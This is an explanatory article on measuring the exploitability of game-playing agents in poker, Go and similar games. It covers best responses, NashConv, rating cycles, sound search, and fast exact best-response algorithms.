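# Measuring how exploitable a game-playing agent is when exact best responses cannot be computed

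## Strategies, best responses and exploitability

In game theory, the exploitability of a strategy for a two-player game is how much it loses, relative to optimal play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. Researchers use it to measure the worst-case performance of programs for poker, Go and similar games, whereas a tournament measures performance only against the rivals that entered. A strategy with zero exploitability is optimal, so even an opponent who knew the complete strategy in advance could not expect to profit from it. Computers can calculate exploitability exactly for limit poker and smaller games. No-limit poker and Go are far too large for that, so researchers search for an opponent that beats the program and use its winnings as a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

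### Games and strategies

A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins the other loses. Poker for money is zero-sum if the house takes no cut, and so are chess and Go if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree in which every point is a game state. The tree branches wherever a player chooses an action or a chance event occurs, such as the deal of a card. Each end point is labeled with the payoffs.

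Unlike chess and Go players, poker players cannot see the whole game state, because each holds cards hidden from the other. An information set is the set of all game states that a player cannot tell apart when it must act. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) uses Kuhn poker as an illustration, a toy game with three cards and a single bet. A player who holds the queen faces either the jack or the king. These two game states belong to the same information set, so the player has to treat them alike. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, few enough to write out on a page.

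A strategy assigns a probability to each legal action at every information set. It is pure, or deterministic, if it always puts all the probability on one action, and mixed otherwise. Textbooks often reserve "mixed" for a lottery over complete pure plans, and use "behavioural" for a strategy that randomises afresh at each decision. The two are equivalent for players who remember their own past moves. Hidden information makes mixing necessary, because a poker player who bets only with strong cards shows the opponent when to fold. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, contrasts this with chess, where some deterministic strategy is always optimal.

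In most games the seats differ. For example, White moves first in chess, and one poker player acts before the other. An agent, meaning a complete game-playing program, therefore needs a strategy for each seat, s₁ and s₂.

### Best responses and the value of a game

Let u₁(s₁, s₂) be the average earnings of the player in seat 1 when seat 1 plays s₁ and seat 2 plays s₂, and let u₂(s₁, s₂) = −u₁(s₁, s₂) be the other player's. A best response to s₁, written b(s₁), is a strategy for seat 2 that earns the most possible against s₁. The best-responding player knows every probability in s₁, but not its opponent's private cards or the outcome of the next random choice. It never needs to randomise, because with s₁ fixed, the agent under test is part of the environment, like the deck, and a mixture of two actions earns no more than the better of the two.

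A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in two-player zero-sum games, the most player 1 can guarantee itself equals the least player 2 can hold it to. This amount is the game value, v₁ for seat 1 and v₂ = −v₁ for seat 2. Schmid shows that the equilibrium strategies in these games are exactly the ones with the best worst case, so "optimal" describes both. An optimal player in seat i earns at least vᵢ on average against any opponent. With three or more players, equilibrium strategies lose this guarantee and equilibria need not share a single value, which is why exploitability is better suited to the two-player case.

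The value of a seat is not always zero. Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer in two-player limit hold'em has an advantage, so even a perfect player in the other seat loses money on average against a perfect dealer. The advantage cancels over one game in each seat, so a perfect player at worst breaks even on average.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy in one seat is the gap between the game value and the result against a best response:

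εᵢ(sᵢ) = vᵢ − uᵢ(sᵢ, b(sᵢ))

No strategy has a worst case better than the game value, so the gap is never negative. It is zero only for optimal strategies.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game's value is 0 for both players, and the optimal strategy plays each throw with probability 1/3. Suppose a player instead throws rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the games, loses a quarter and ties the rest, averaging 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. Always throwing rock averages 0 against this player, and always throwing scissors averages −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is the game's value minus the player's average score against paper, or 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. A player who always throws rock loses every game to paper, so its exploitability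 is 1, the maximum possible.

A best response is specialised to its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper wins every game against a player who always plays rock, but would lose every game to one who always plays scissors. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that the optimal strategy, which plays each move a third of the time, only ties with always-rock on average. This is one reason why match results can mislead.

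For large poker games the formula has a snag: nobody knows v₁ and v₂, and finding them is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, get round this by averaging over the two seats. Add up the two gaps:

ε₁(s₁) + ε₂(s₂) = (v₁ + v₂) − u₁(s₁, b(s₁)) − u₂(b(s₂), s₂)

The bracket is zero, because v₂ = −v₁. Whatever the agent loses the best response wins, so the two remaining terms are the winnings of the best responses, and the agent's exploitability is half their sum:

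ε(s) = ½ × [u₂(s₁, b(s₁)) + u₁(b(s₂), s₂)]

One can therefore play a best response against the agent from both seats, average the winnings and never learn the game value at all.

A poker player who folds every hand illustrates the cancellation. Before any betting, both players must put in money called blinds. With two players, the dealer pays the small blind and the other player pays the big blind, which is twice as large. Poker researchers count results in thousandths of a big blind per game, or mbb/g (some papers write mb/g or mb/h). The folding player loses 500 mbb/g as dealer and 1,000 in the other seat. If the dealer wins d mbb/g on average under optimal play, the folding player falls short of optimal play by 500 + d as dealer and by 1,000 − d in the other seat. These gaps add up to 1,500 for any d, so the average is 750 mbb/g.

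That 750 mbb/g is a useful reference point because anyone can lose at that rate without looking at the cards. Johanson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a strong professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues treat anything under 1 mbb/g as practically zero. They imagine someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, which is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, so a strategy that loses 1 mbb/g on average would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead at the end.

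### NashConv and the factor of two

Many papers and software packages report a different quantity, NashConv:

NashConv(s) = ε₁(s₁) + ε₂(s₂)

NashConv is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's strategy stays fixed. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is twice the exploitability. For example, always folding in poker has an exploitability of 750 mbb/g and a NashConv of 1,500 mbb/g. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching, so ε limits the larger of the two gains, not their sum or average.

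NashConv and exploitability are easy to confuse. OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games, reports NashConv, and *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) halves that output to get exploitability. Older papers also differ in which measure they report. For a player that always calls in limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues list an exploitability of 1,163 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per game), while Timbers and colleagues list a NashConv of 2.33 big blinds per game. The second figure is about twice the first because it has not been halved, though both describe the same weakness.

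### Limit hold'em, no-limit hold'em and Go

Most exact measurements, and most of the early bounds, come from two-player ("heads-up") Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards. Five public cards follow in groups of three, one and one, with a round of betting before the first group and after each group, for a total of four rounds. A player may fold and give up the pot, call to match the opponent's bet, or raise it. A player who faces no bet may also check (pass). If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. In limit hold'em, the rules set the size of every bet and allow at most four bets in a round. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole-dollar amount from a minimum up to everything they have left. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, long the main contest for poker programs, moved in 2010 to a no-limit game with blinds of $50 and $100, in which each player starts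 every hand with $20,000, or 200 big blinds.

Johanson (2013) calculated the exact sizes of these games in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*. The last column treats hands as the same if swapping suits makes them identical.

| Heads-up game | Game states | Information sets | After merging equivalent hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3.16 × 10¹⁷ | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | 1.38 × 10¹³ |
| No-limit, $1–$2 blinds, $400 stacks | 1.38 × 10⁵¹ | 1.39 × 10⁴⁸ | 6.00 × 10⁴⁶ |
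| No-limit, $50–$100 blinds, $20,000 stacks | 6.31 × 10¹⁶⁴ | 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ | 2.76 × 10¹⁶⁰ |

Limit poker has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points and no-limit has roughly 10¹⁶⁰. Timbers and colleagues put Go at around 10¹⁷⁰. These exponents are imperfect measures of difficulty. The two no-limit games in the table have the same stacks in big blinds, and the larger one is bigger by a factor of 10¹¹³ only because its chips are finer. Bets of $99 and $101 from a $20,000 stack lead to different information sets, though the difference would matter to hardly any player.

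Computing an exact best response requires taking every game state into account, so the computation time grows in proportion to the number of states. This is just feasible for limit hold'em, but for no-limit hold'em and Go we can only compute a lower bound on exploitability. A best response by definition earns at least as much as any other strategy, so the average winnings of any legal opponent over both seats give such a bound. The more the opponent wins, the tighter the bound. Against the rock-heavy player above, always playing paper gives the full 0.25, while always playing rock gives an uninformative bound of 0.

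Go and chess pose a further problem because every game ends in a win, loss or draw. Timbers and colleagues and Schmid both point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Exploitability is a much finer scale in poker, where bad play can lose anything from a small fraction of a blind to several blinds.

### How the programs arrive at their strategies

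*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard way to compute a near-optimal poker strategy. Two copies of the program play each other repeatedly, and at every information set the program keeps a running total of regret for each action. Regret is how much more the action would have earned than the strategy the program followed, weighted by how likely the cards and the opponent's play were to lead there. In the next round, the program chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. The average of the strategies from all rounds, not the last strategy, approaches an equilibrium, and the bound on the remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

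CFR needs a lot of memory because it stores numbers for every action at every information set. Johanson calculated that a standard version would need 523 terabytes for limit hold'em and about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes for the large no-limit game (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes). Programmers therefore solve a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction. Card abstraction merges similar hands. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands by strength into ten groups and split each group into ten again at every later round, which reduced limit hold'em from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets to 5.73 × 10⁷. Betting abstraction removes most of the bet sizes, and may leave only a bet the size of the pot and a bet of all the player's chips. When a real opponent bets an amount that isn't in the abstraction, a translation rule maps it to one that is, so the program responds to a bet of $101 as if it were $100.

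Go programs such as AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi, combine a neural network with a tree search (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, the search follows many lines of play from the current position. It favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that it has seldom tried. The program then picks its move according to how often the search tried each one. The number of positions the search examines, called visits, is the usual measure of how much searching the program does. The network trains on games the program plays against itself, learning to predict the search's choices and the eventual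 winner.

CFR provably drives exploitability towards zero in whatever game it solves, full or abstract. AlphaZero-style training has no comparable guarantee. Schmid constructs a small perfect-information game in which two players repeatedly switch to a best response against each other's last strategy. They cycle forever, and at every step one of them is highly exploitable. AlphaZero changes its network far more gradually, but improving through self-play does not alone rule out the same problem.

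## Why match results cannot stand in for exploitability

Let u(s, t) be the average earnings of an agent s against an opponent t, over equally many games in each seat. A match result, a rating and a worst-case result all come from this quantity, but they differ in which opponents count:

- A match result is u(s, t) for one chosen opponent t.
- A rating summarises u(s, t) over a population, such as the entrants in a tournament.
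- The worst-case result is the lowest u(s, t) over all legal opponents. Exploitability is this number with the sign reversed.

An agent's loss in a match gives a lower bound on its exploitability, but no upper bound follows from a win, however long the match, because an untested opponent might have done better against the agent.

### Cycles and ratings

Skill in many games is non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Rock, paper and scissors form such a cycle. Another occurs in Go, where an adversary trained against the very strong program KataGo beats it but loses to human amateurs, who would lose to KataGo.

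Ratings hide these cycles. The best known system, Elo, gives each player a number r and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points means an expected win rate of 76%. After each game the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, by more if the result was a surprise. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings settle once each player's predicted total of wins against the field equals its actual total. The ratings therefore depend only on these totals, not on who beat whom. Rock, paper and scissors all end up with the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest between paper and rock.

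They found a cycle in published results for Go programs. It involved Zen, an older program, and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network (which estimates who is winning) and one with a policy network (which proposes moves). Elo ratings fitted to these three and five other AlphaGo versions picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings:

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the program named first | Elo's prediction |
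|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

A player's rating also depends on who else is in the league. In a league of one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player, all three have equal records. If a second scissors player joins, rock wins two of its three pairings and paper wins only one, although nobody has changed how they play. Ratings can depend on who is in the league even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Ratings that fit the first two results imply that A beats C only about 57% of the time. No set of ratings fits all three results, and the fitted ratings change as near-copies of one player join.

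Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called Nash averaging, which weights agents by the equilibrium of a game where each side picks one agent from the league. Two identical scissors players then share the weight of one, so copies make no difference. Missing opponents are a bigger problem than copies, because no weighting can reveal an agent's weakness if the league has no opponent that exploits it.

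Using the result against the most damaging opponent in the league, instead of the average, helps only partly. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tried this on a collection of bots that play many rounds in a row and try to predict each other. On average, the most damaging bot won 75% of what a newly trained exploiter won from the same victim. For most victims, the figure was between 50% and 100%.

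### What an optimal strategy wins from weak opponents

An agent's margin of defeat against an equilibrium strategy is not a reliable measure of its exploitability either. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock ties on average with the equilibrium strategy, because all three throws do equally well against it. An agent loses to an equilibrium strategy only by choosing actions that do worse than others against that strategy. In poker, folding a very strong hand does worse, but bluffing too often may not, if the equilibrium strategy calls just often enough to make bluffing and checking equally profitable. The extra bluffs then lose money only against an opponent who adjusts to them.

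An early version of the work by Timbers and colleagues measured how much of an opponent's exploitability a match against an equilibrium strategy can miss. They used Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. One player used a strategy from CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, with an exploitability of about 0.00001 after 1,000 training iterations. The other was an agent trained through self-play with A2C, a general-purpose reinforcement-learning method that learns both to choose actions and to predict their results. The researchers chose this agent as an example of an exploitable player, not a strong one.

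CFR+ won an average of 0.72 chips a game from an A2C agent over 1,024 games. A best response would have won around 2.4 chips a game, which is the agent's exploitability, so CFR+ won only about 30% of the maximum. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with dice, CFR+ won 0.655 a game from another A2C agent, which was 87% of the maximum. An equilibrium strategy like CFR+'s may therefore win nearly as much from a weak opponent as a best response would, or less than a third as much, and the match score isn't enough to tell which.

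### How often the rankings disagree

*Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (Davis, Burch and Bowling, 2014) collects several cases from poker in which match results and exploitability disagree. Kevin Waugh played a pool of Leduc strategies against each other and compared their ranks with their exploitability. The correlation was 0.15 when he ranked them by average winnings and 0.30 when he repeatedly eliminated the strategy with the worst result. In limit hold'em, a strategy built to be as hard to exploit as its card abstraction allowed did worse in one-on-one play than an ordinary CFR strategy from the same abstraction. The winner of the 2010 computer poker competition was also more exploitable than some of the programs it beat.

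Newer learning methods show the same pattern. *NashDreamer* (2026) compares five of them at 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. The method that won the round robin had the second-highest exploitability, 1.169. MMD lost to all four rivals but was less exploitable, at 1.022.

Timbers and colleagues report a similar case from Go in the published version of their work. Two AlphaZero-style programs differed only in how they trained the network that predicts the result. One won 23.25% of its games against the other, so a developer choosing by match results would have dropped it. But a trained exploiter beat the losing program in about 20% of games and the winning program in 40%. These figures are lower bounds on exploitability, and a better training schedule later produced exploiters that won around 90% of games, so which program is more exploitable remains open.

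Match results still carry some information about exploitability. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) ranked a range of learning algorithms by both measures and found similar patterns. Some of those algorithms were far behind the rest, and a strategy full of gross errors will tend to lose both to ordinary opponents and to a best response. Match play is probably least reliable as a guide to exploitability among programs of similar strength. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes closely matched agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic that were 28 points apart against a learner trained to beat them. There was only one training run per agent, so part of that gap may be luck.

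### When every beatable program scores the same

Exploitability also has weaknesses, and the worst affects Go and similar games. In a game with no chance, hidden information or draws, one side can always force a win. Against a program that always plays the same move in the same position, a best response wins from that side whatever the program does. From the other side, it wins only if the program makes a move that gives up its forced win.

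The best response therefore scores either +1 and −1 over the two seats, for an exploitability of 0, or +1 and +1, for an exploitability of 1. This means a single losing line counts as much as resigning every game. Nobody expects a Go program to play perfectly on a full-size board, so the exact exploitability of any deterministic program is almost certainly 1. Even if we could compute it, it would be useless for comparing these programs.

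The problem is less severe if a program's search varies from game to game, because a winning line against it then works only some of the time, and exploitability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It is still impossible to tell from that value whether the exploit was obvious or took an enormous search to find.

Poker has a milder version of the same problem. In Leduc, always folding has an exploitability of 1, and a CFR+ strategy stopped after seven rounds of training has one of 1.01. Timbers and colleagues trained a best response against each, and the learning curves showed that the CFR+ strategy was harder to exploit. This suggests reporting how much effort an exploit took alongside how much it won, in Go as well as in poker.

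### Opponents who know the whole strategy

Computing a best response requires the agent's complete strategy, which real opponents rarely have. This is Davis and colleagues' main objection to exploitability as a measure. In large games, an opponent couldn't calculate a best response during a match even if it knew the full strategy, and having to learn the strategy from play makes the task much harder. They compare two imaginary strategies with equal exploitability, one that loses the maximum whenever the opponent makes a certain opening move and another that loses the maximum only to a single complete counter-strategy. Opponents would soon discover the opening move but might never find the counter-strategy. Johanson and colleagues, who computed exact best responses to competition poker programs, likewise doubted that an adversary without the full strategy could win as much as the best response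 did.

Davis and colleagues proposed testing an agent against a series of increasingly strong exploiters. They used UCT, a tree-search method that learns a counter-strategy by sampling play against the agent. With no samples it plays at random, and as the number of samples grows it approaches a best response. The researchers also modified CFR to train Leduc poker strategies against UCT opponents with a given number of samples. These strategies earned more than a near-equilibrium strategy did against UCT opponents with that many samples or fewer. They were highly exploitable, and UCT opponents with far more samples beat them. Exploitability alone would rank them well below the near-equilibrium strategy, even though weaker opponents could not exploit them.

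An attacker doesn't need to be told a program's strategy if they can play it as often as they like, because they can train against it. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained exploiters against a superhuman agent for a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. The best exploiter won 90.5% of its games against the agent, and still won 85.8% after a change to the agent's search. Exploiting a fixed agent is much easier than being hard to exploit, because the exploiter doesn't have to balance the probabilities of its own actions.

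An agent that does well at first could do poorly later, once opponents learn how it plays. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) treats results among human players as the most important measure of its agent in the seven-player game, but notes that those players may adapt once the agent joins them. The researchers therefore trained an exploiter against the agent and had expert humans play repeatedly against six copies of it.

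### Programs that change as they play

Exploitability is defined for a fixed strategy, but a program that searches during play may carry information from one decision or game to the next. Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games*, illustrate the problem with a small game. Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails. A public random event then puts player 2 in situation A or situation B with equal probability, and player 2 also picks heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the picks match. Player 2 plays optimally if its probability of heads, averaged over A and B, is one half.

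Now suppose player 2 is a program that picks heads in whichever situation it meets first, picks tails in the other, and remembers both choices for later games. Researchers used to test such programs by asking for a move in every situation and calculating the exploitability of the resulting table. Here the table has either heads in A and tails in B, or the reverse, and both versions have zero exploitability. But the program always picks heads in its first game, so an opponent who picks heads is certain to win that game.

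Šustr and colleagues replace exploitability with a measure called soundness. A program is (k, ε)-sound if, over any series of at least k games, it earns on average at least as much against every opponent as some fixed ε-equilibrium strategy would. For a program with a fixed strategy, soundness is equivalent to exploitability. For other programs, the calculation must cover every possible course of the series, so its size grows exponentially with the number of games. The difference matters in practice. Online Outcome Sampling, a search method whose inventors had claimed that it converges to equilibrium, turned out to be highly exploitable in two small games.

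*Student of Games* (2021), which describes a program for both perfect- and imperfect-information games, uses a method that needs less computation and reports a minimum and a maximum exploitability. If the two are close, the program's memory of earlier searches has little effect on its exploitability. Resetting a program before each game stops memory from carrying over between games, but not within a game.

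### Which measure suits which use

For a tournament with a known field, results against that field are the right measure because they decide who wins. An agent meant to win money from weak players should instead be measured by its winnings as a share of what a best response would win. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports this share for a poker agent trained to exploit mistakes, and also tests the agent against an equilibrium strategy to check that its basic play has not suffered. *StratFormer* uses exploitability to measure how much safety, if any, an agent gives up when it leaves equilibrium play to punish an opponent.

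Exploitability, or the best available lower bound on it, is the better measure for a program that strangers can download or play without limit. It is also the natural test for an algorithm meant to find equilibria. Fixed test opponents are risky in these cases. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they can favor brittle agents that have only learned the opponents' quirks.

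Many researchers now report both match results and exploitability. *NashPG* (2025) calculates exploitability exactly for Kuhn and Leduc poker. For larger games, it trains a new exploiter against each saved version of the agent and also reports matches of 1,024 games against the final version of each rival.

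## Computing a best response exactly

Because a fixed agent is in effect part of the environment, a computer can find a best response by working backwards from the ends of the game and picking the most profitable action at each decision. With hidden information, the best responder has to act the same way in every game state of an information set, so the computer must also calculate how likely each state is.

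### The recursion

These likelihoods come from each game state's reach probability, which is the product of the probabilities of all chance events and agent actions leading to that state. The product leaves out the best responder's own actions. The responder remembers these actions, so they are the same for every state in an information set and cannot affect which action is best there.

Johanson and colleagues describe the standard algorithm as a single walk through the game tree from the best responder's point of view:

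- On the way down, the algorithm carries the reach probabilities along and multiplies in each chance event and each action by the agent.
- At an end point, it takes every game state that the best responder cannot rule out, multiplies the payoff by the reach probability, and adds up the results.
- At the best responder's own decisions, it returns the value of the best action.
- At the agent's decisions and at chance events, it adds up the values of the branches. It doesn't need to average them, because the reach probabilities already contain the weights.

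The value at the root of the tree is what the best response earns on average, and the actions chosen along the way make up the best response. Repeating the computation from the other seat and averaging the two values gives the agent's exploitability.

The agent's range is the probability of each hand it could hold, given its actions so far. Dividing each hand's reach probability by the total for all its possible hands would give this range. The algorithm can skip the division because it would scale the value of every action at that decision by the same factor, so the best action would stay the same.

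### A betting example

Suppose there is 1 chip in the pot and the agent holds a winning or a losing hand with equal chance. It can bet 1 chip or check. It always bets a winning hand, and it bluffs with a losing hand with probability b. If the agent checks, the players show their hands and the better hand wins the pot. If it bets, the other player (the caller) can fold or call. From this point on, the caller earns 0 by folding, 2 by calling a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and −1 by calling a winning hand. When the agent checks a losing hand, the caller earns 1.

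After a bet, the reach probability is 0.5 for the winning hand and 0.5b for the losing hand. Calling is therefore worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5b × 2 = b − 0.5, and folding is worth 0. The caller takes the larger of the two. After a check, the agent can only have the losing hand, with a reach probability of 0.5(1 − b), and the caller collects the pot. Adding the two branches gives the value of the best response:

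V(b) = 0.5(1 − b) + max(0, b − 0.5)

| Bluffing probability b | After a check | Calling a bet | Folding to a bet | Best response earns | Exploitability in this seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

At b = 0.5, calling and folding each earn the caller 0.25 of the pot. At b = 0.8, calling every bet earns 0.40. At b = 0.2, folding to every bet also earns 0.40, because the agent gives up so many pots by checking.

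The last column requires the game value, which is 0.25 for the caller. The caller can guarantee that much by calling half of all bets. A bluff then wins 1 chip half the time and loses 1 chip half the time, so it earns the agent nothing on average, the same as checking. Betting a winning hand earns the agent 1.5 on average. The agent therefore can't average more than 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the caller.

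If the algorithm instead picked the best action separately in each game state, the caller in this example would call every bluff and fold to every winning hand, as if it could see the agent's cards. At b = 0.5 the caller would seem to earn 0.75, and an optimal agent would look badly exploitable.

### The size of limit hold'em

The walk visits each game state only once, but limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states by Johanson and colleagues' count, and a computer examining three billion per second would take about ten years. Johanson's later count, in the table of game sizes above, is about a third of that, which would still take more than three years at the same speed. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, estimates that a naive calculation could take decades of processor time.

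As a result, nobody knew how exploitable the leading programs were. The first program based on game theory dates from 2003, and a later one, Polaris, beat human professionals in 2008. Both aimed to approximate an equilibrium, and newer programs beat older ones, but until 2011 researchers couldn't check whether exploitability was falling.

### Four ways to save work

The 2011 method by Johanson and colleagues gives the same answer as the standard algorithm, but avoids most of the work in four ways.

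**Walking the public tree.** For each hand the best responder could hold, the standard algorithm goes through the betting and looks up what the agent would do with each of the agent's possible hands. Most of these lookups are repeated, because the agent can't see the best responder's cards and so acts the same way whatever they are. The faster method instead walks through a tree of public states, each defined by the betting and the public cards. In a toy game where each player holds one of two possible cards, this merges four copies of every betting sequence into one.

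The method passes down a list of reach probabilities, one for each hand the agent may hold, and returns a list of values, one for each hand the best responder may hold. At the best responder's decisions, it picks the best action for each hand separately, so the best responder still uses only information it would have. The arithmetic is the same as before, but because of the reordering, the method now looks up each part of the agent's strategy once and uses it for up to 1,326 hands. These lookups are a serious bottleneck when a strategy takes up many gigabytes on disk. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

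**Evaluating showdowns in order of strength.** Once all five public cards are on the table, 47 cards remain, so each player has 1,081 possible hands. Comparing each of one player's hands with each of the other's takes more than a million comparisons at each end point. But the result depends only on which hand is stronger, so for each of the best responder's hands, the program needs only the total reach probability of the agent's weaker, equal and stronger hands. It can find these totals by sorting the hands by strength and working upwards from the weakest, tracking where the weaker hands end and the stronger ones begin. The work then grows in proportion to n, the number of hands, rather than n².

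The two players can't hold the same card, so these totals include some impossible hands. The program corrects them by subtracting the agent's hands that contain the best responder's first card, then those that contain its second. This subtracts the hand with both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, slightly longer than the evaluation itself, but the program can reuse one sort for every betting sequence that ends with the same public cards. In hold'em, the procedure ran 7.7 times faster than comparing all pairs. Johanson credits the idea to his co-authors Zinkevich and Waugh. Similar shortcuts exist outside poker, for example in games where each player's private information adds a separate amount to the payoff.

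**Merging equivalent suits.** No suit outranks another in hold'em, so a two of hearts is as good as a two of spades until other cards make one suit more useful. The program examines one deal from each group of equivalent deals and multiplies the result by the size of the group. Merging sets that differ only in the naming of suits reduces the number of three-card sets that can be dealt publicly after the first betting round from 22,100 to 1,755. Over all rounds, it makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This method is valid only if the agent also plays equivalent deals the same way. An agent that bluffed more often with hearts than with spades would need the full calculation.

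**Splitting the tree into independent parts.** The value of a public state depends only on the agent's reach probabilities there and what can happen afterwards. Separate branches of the public tree therefore share no calculations, and different processors can work on them at the same time. Johanson and colleagues split the tree where the first three public cards appear. The first betting round can end in seven ways without a fold, and each can be followed by 1,755 sets of cards, which gives 12,285 subgames for each seat, or 24,570 in total. Each subgame took about four and a half minutes.

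The computation takes 76 days in total on one processor, or just over a day on 72. Combining the results at the top of the tree takes less than a minute more. The method uses no sampling or approximation, so the answer is exact apart from rounding. One result matched an independent calculation from 2007, in which a user of a poker forum worked out how much a player who always raises loses to a best response. The researchers went on to measure more than three dozen strategies, using ten years of processor time, and found that even the best competition program they tested was far from optimal.

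According to Johanson, several later variants of CFR also adopted the public-tree walk, including CFR+, which Bowling and colleagues used to solve limit hold'em. Equilibrium-finding algorithms benefit from the same speedup because they traverse the same tree as a best-response calculation, but many times.

Even with these shortcuts, computing an exact best response in no-limit hold'em remains infeasible. Johanson and colleagues describe the savings as independent, and if so, the shortcuts for the public tree, showdowns and suits together cut the work by a factor of about 18,000. Dividing the 6.31 × 10¹⁶⁴ states of the large no-limit game by 18,000 still leaves more than 10¹⁶⁰. The shortcuts reduce the work caused by the cards, but no-limit is so large because of the number of possible bets.

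### Exact measurement for learning algorithms

A day on 72 processors is acceptable for a finished poker program but far too slow for comparing learning algorithms, which involves thousands of training runs with different settings. At 76 processor-days each, measuring 7,000 strategies would take more than 1,400 processor-years. Researchers who train neural networks have therefore usually calculated exploitability only in tiny games. Most of the two dozen earlier papers listed in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, use Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets. The largest game for which those papers report an exact figure has 24,576 information sets.

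Rudolph and colleagues argue that such games test the wrong skill. An algorithm does well in Leduc by learning very precise probabilities for a few situations that it sees repeatedly, whereas in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen. They therefore wrote exp-a-spiel, a library that calculates exact exploitability for five games with 6 million to 27 million information sets.

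One of these is Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players take turns making higher claims about all four dice until one challenges the other. The rest are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on a board of nine cells. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges. In these versions of both games, neither player can see the other's pieces, and players discover them only by trying to move onto an occupied cell. A player who does this tries another cell under the classical rules but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

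| Game | Game states | Information sets | Value to the first player | Time for a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 | 11 seconds |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 27 seconds |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 27 seconds |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 47 seconds |
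| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 47 seconds |

The times are for a 24-core processor. On the same machine, OpenSpiel's best-response code ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes. On a smaller version of Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, which both programs could handle, OpenSpiel took 527 seconds and exp-a-spiel took 0.45.

The library uses the same recursion in a different notation, called the sequence form. It writes player 1's strategy as a list of numbers x. Each entry belongs to one action at one information set and is the product of the probabilities of all player 1's own actions up to and including that one. A list y does the same for player 2. A matrix A holds the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of chance events, and player 1's average earnings are xᵀAy. The exploitability of the pair is then

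½ × [max over x̂ of x̂ᵀAy − min over ŷ of xᵀAŷ]

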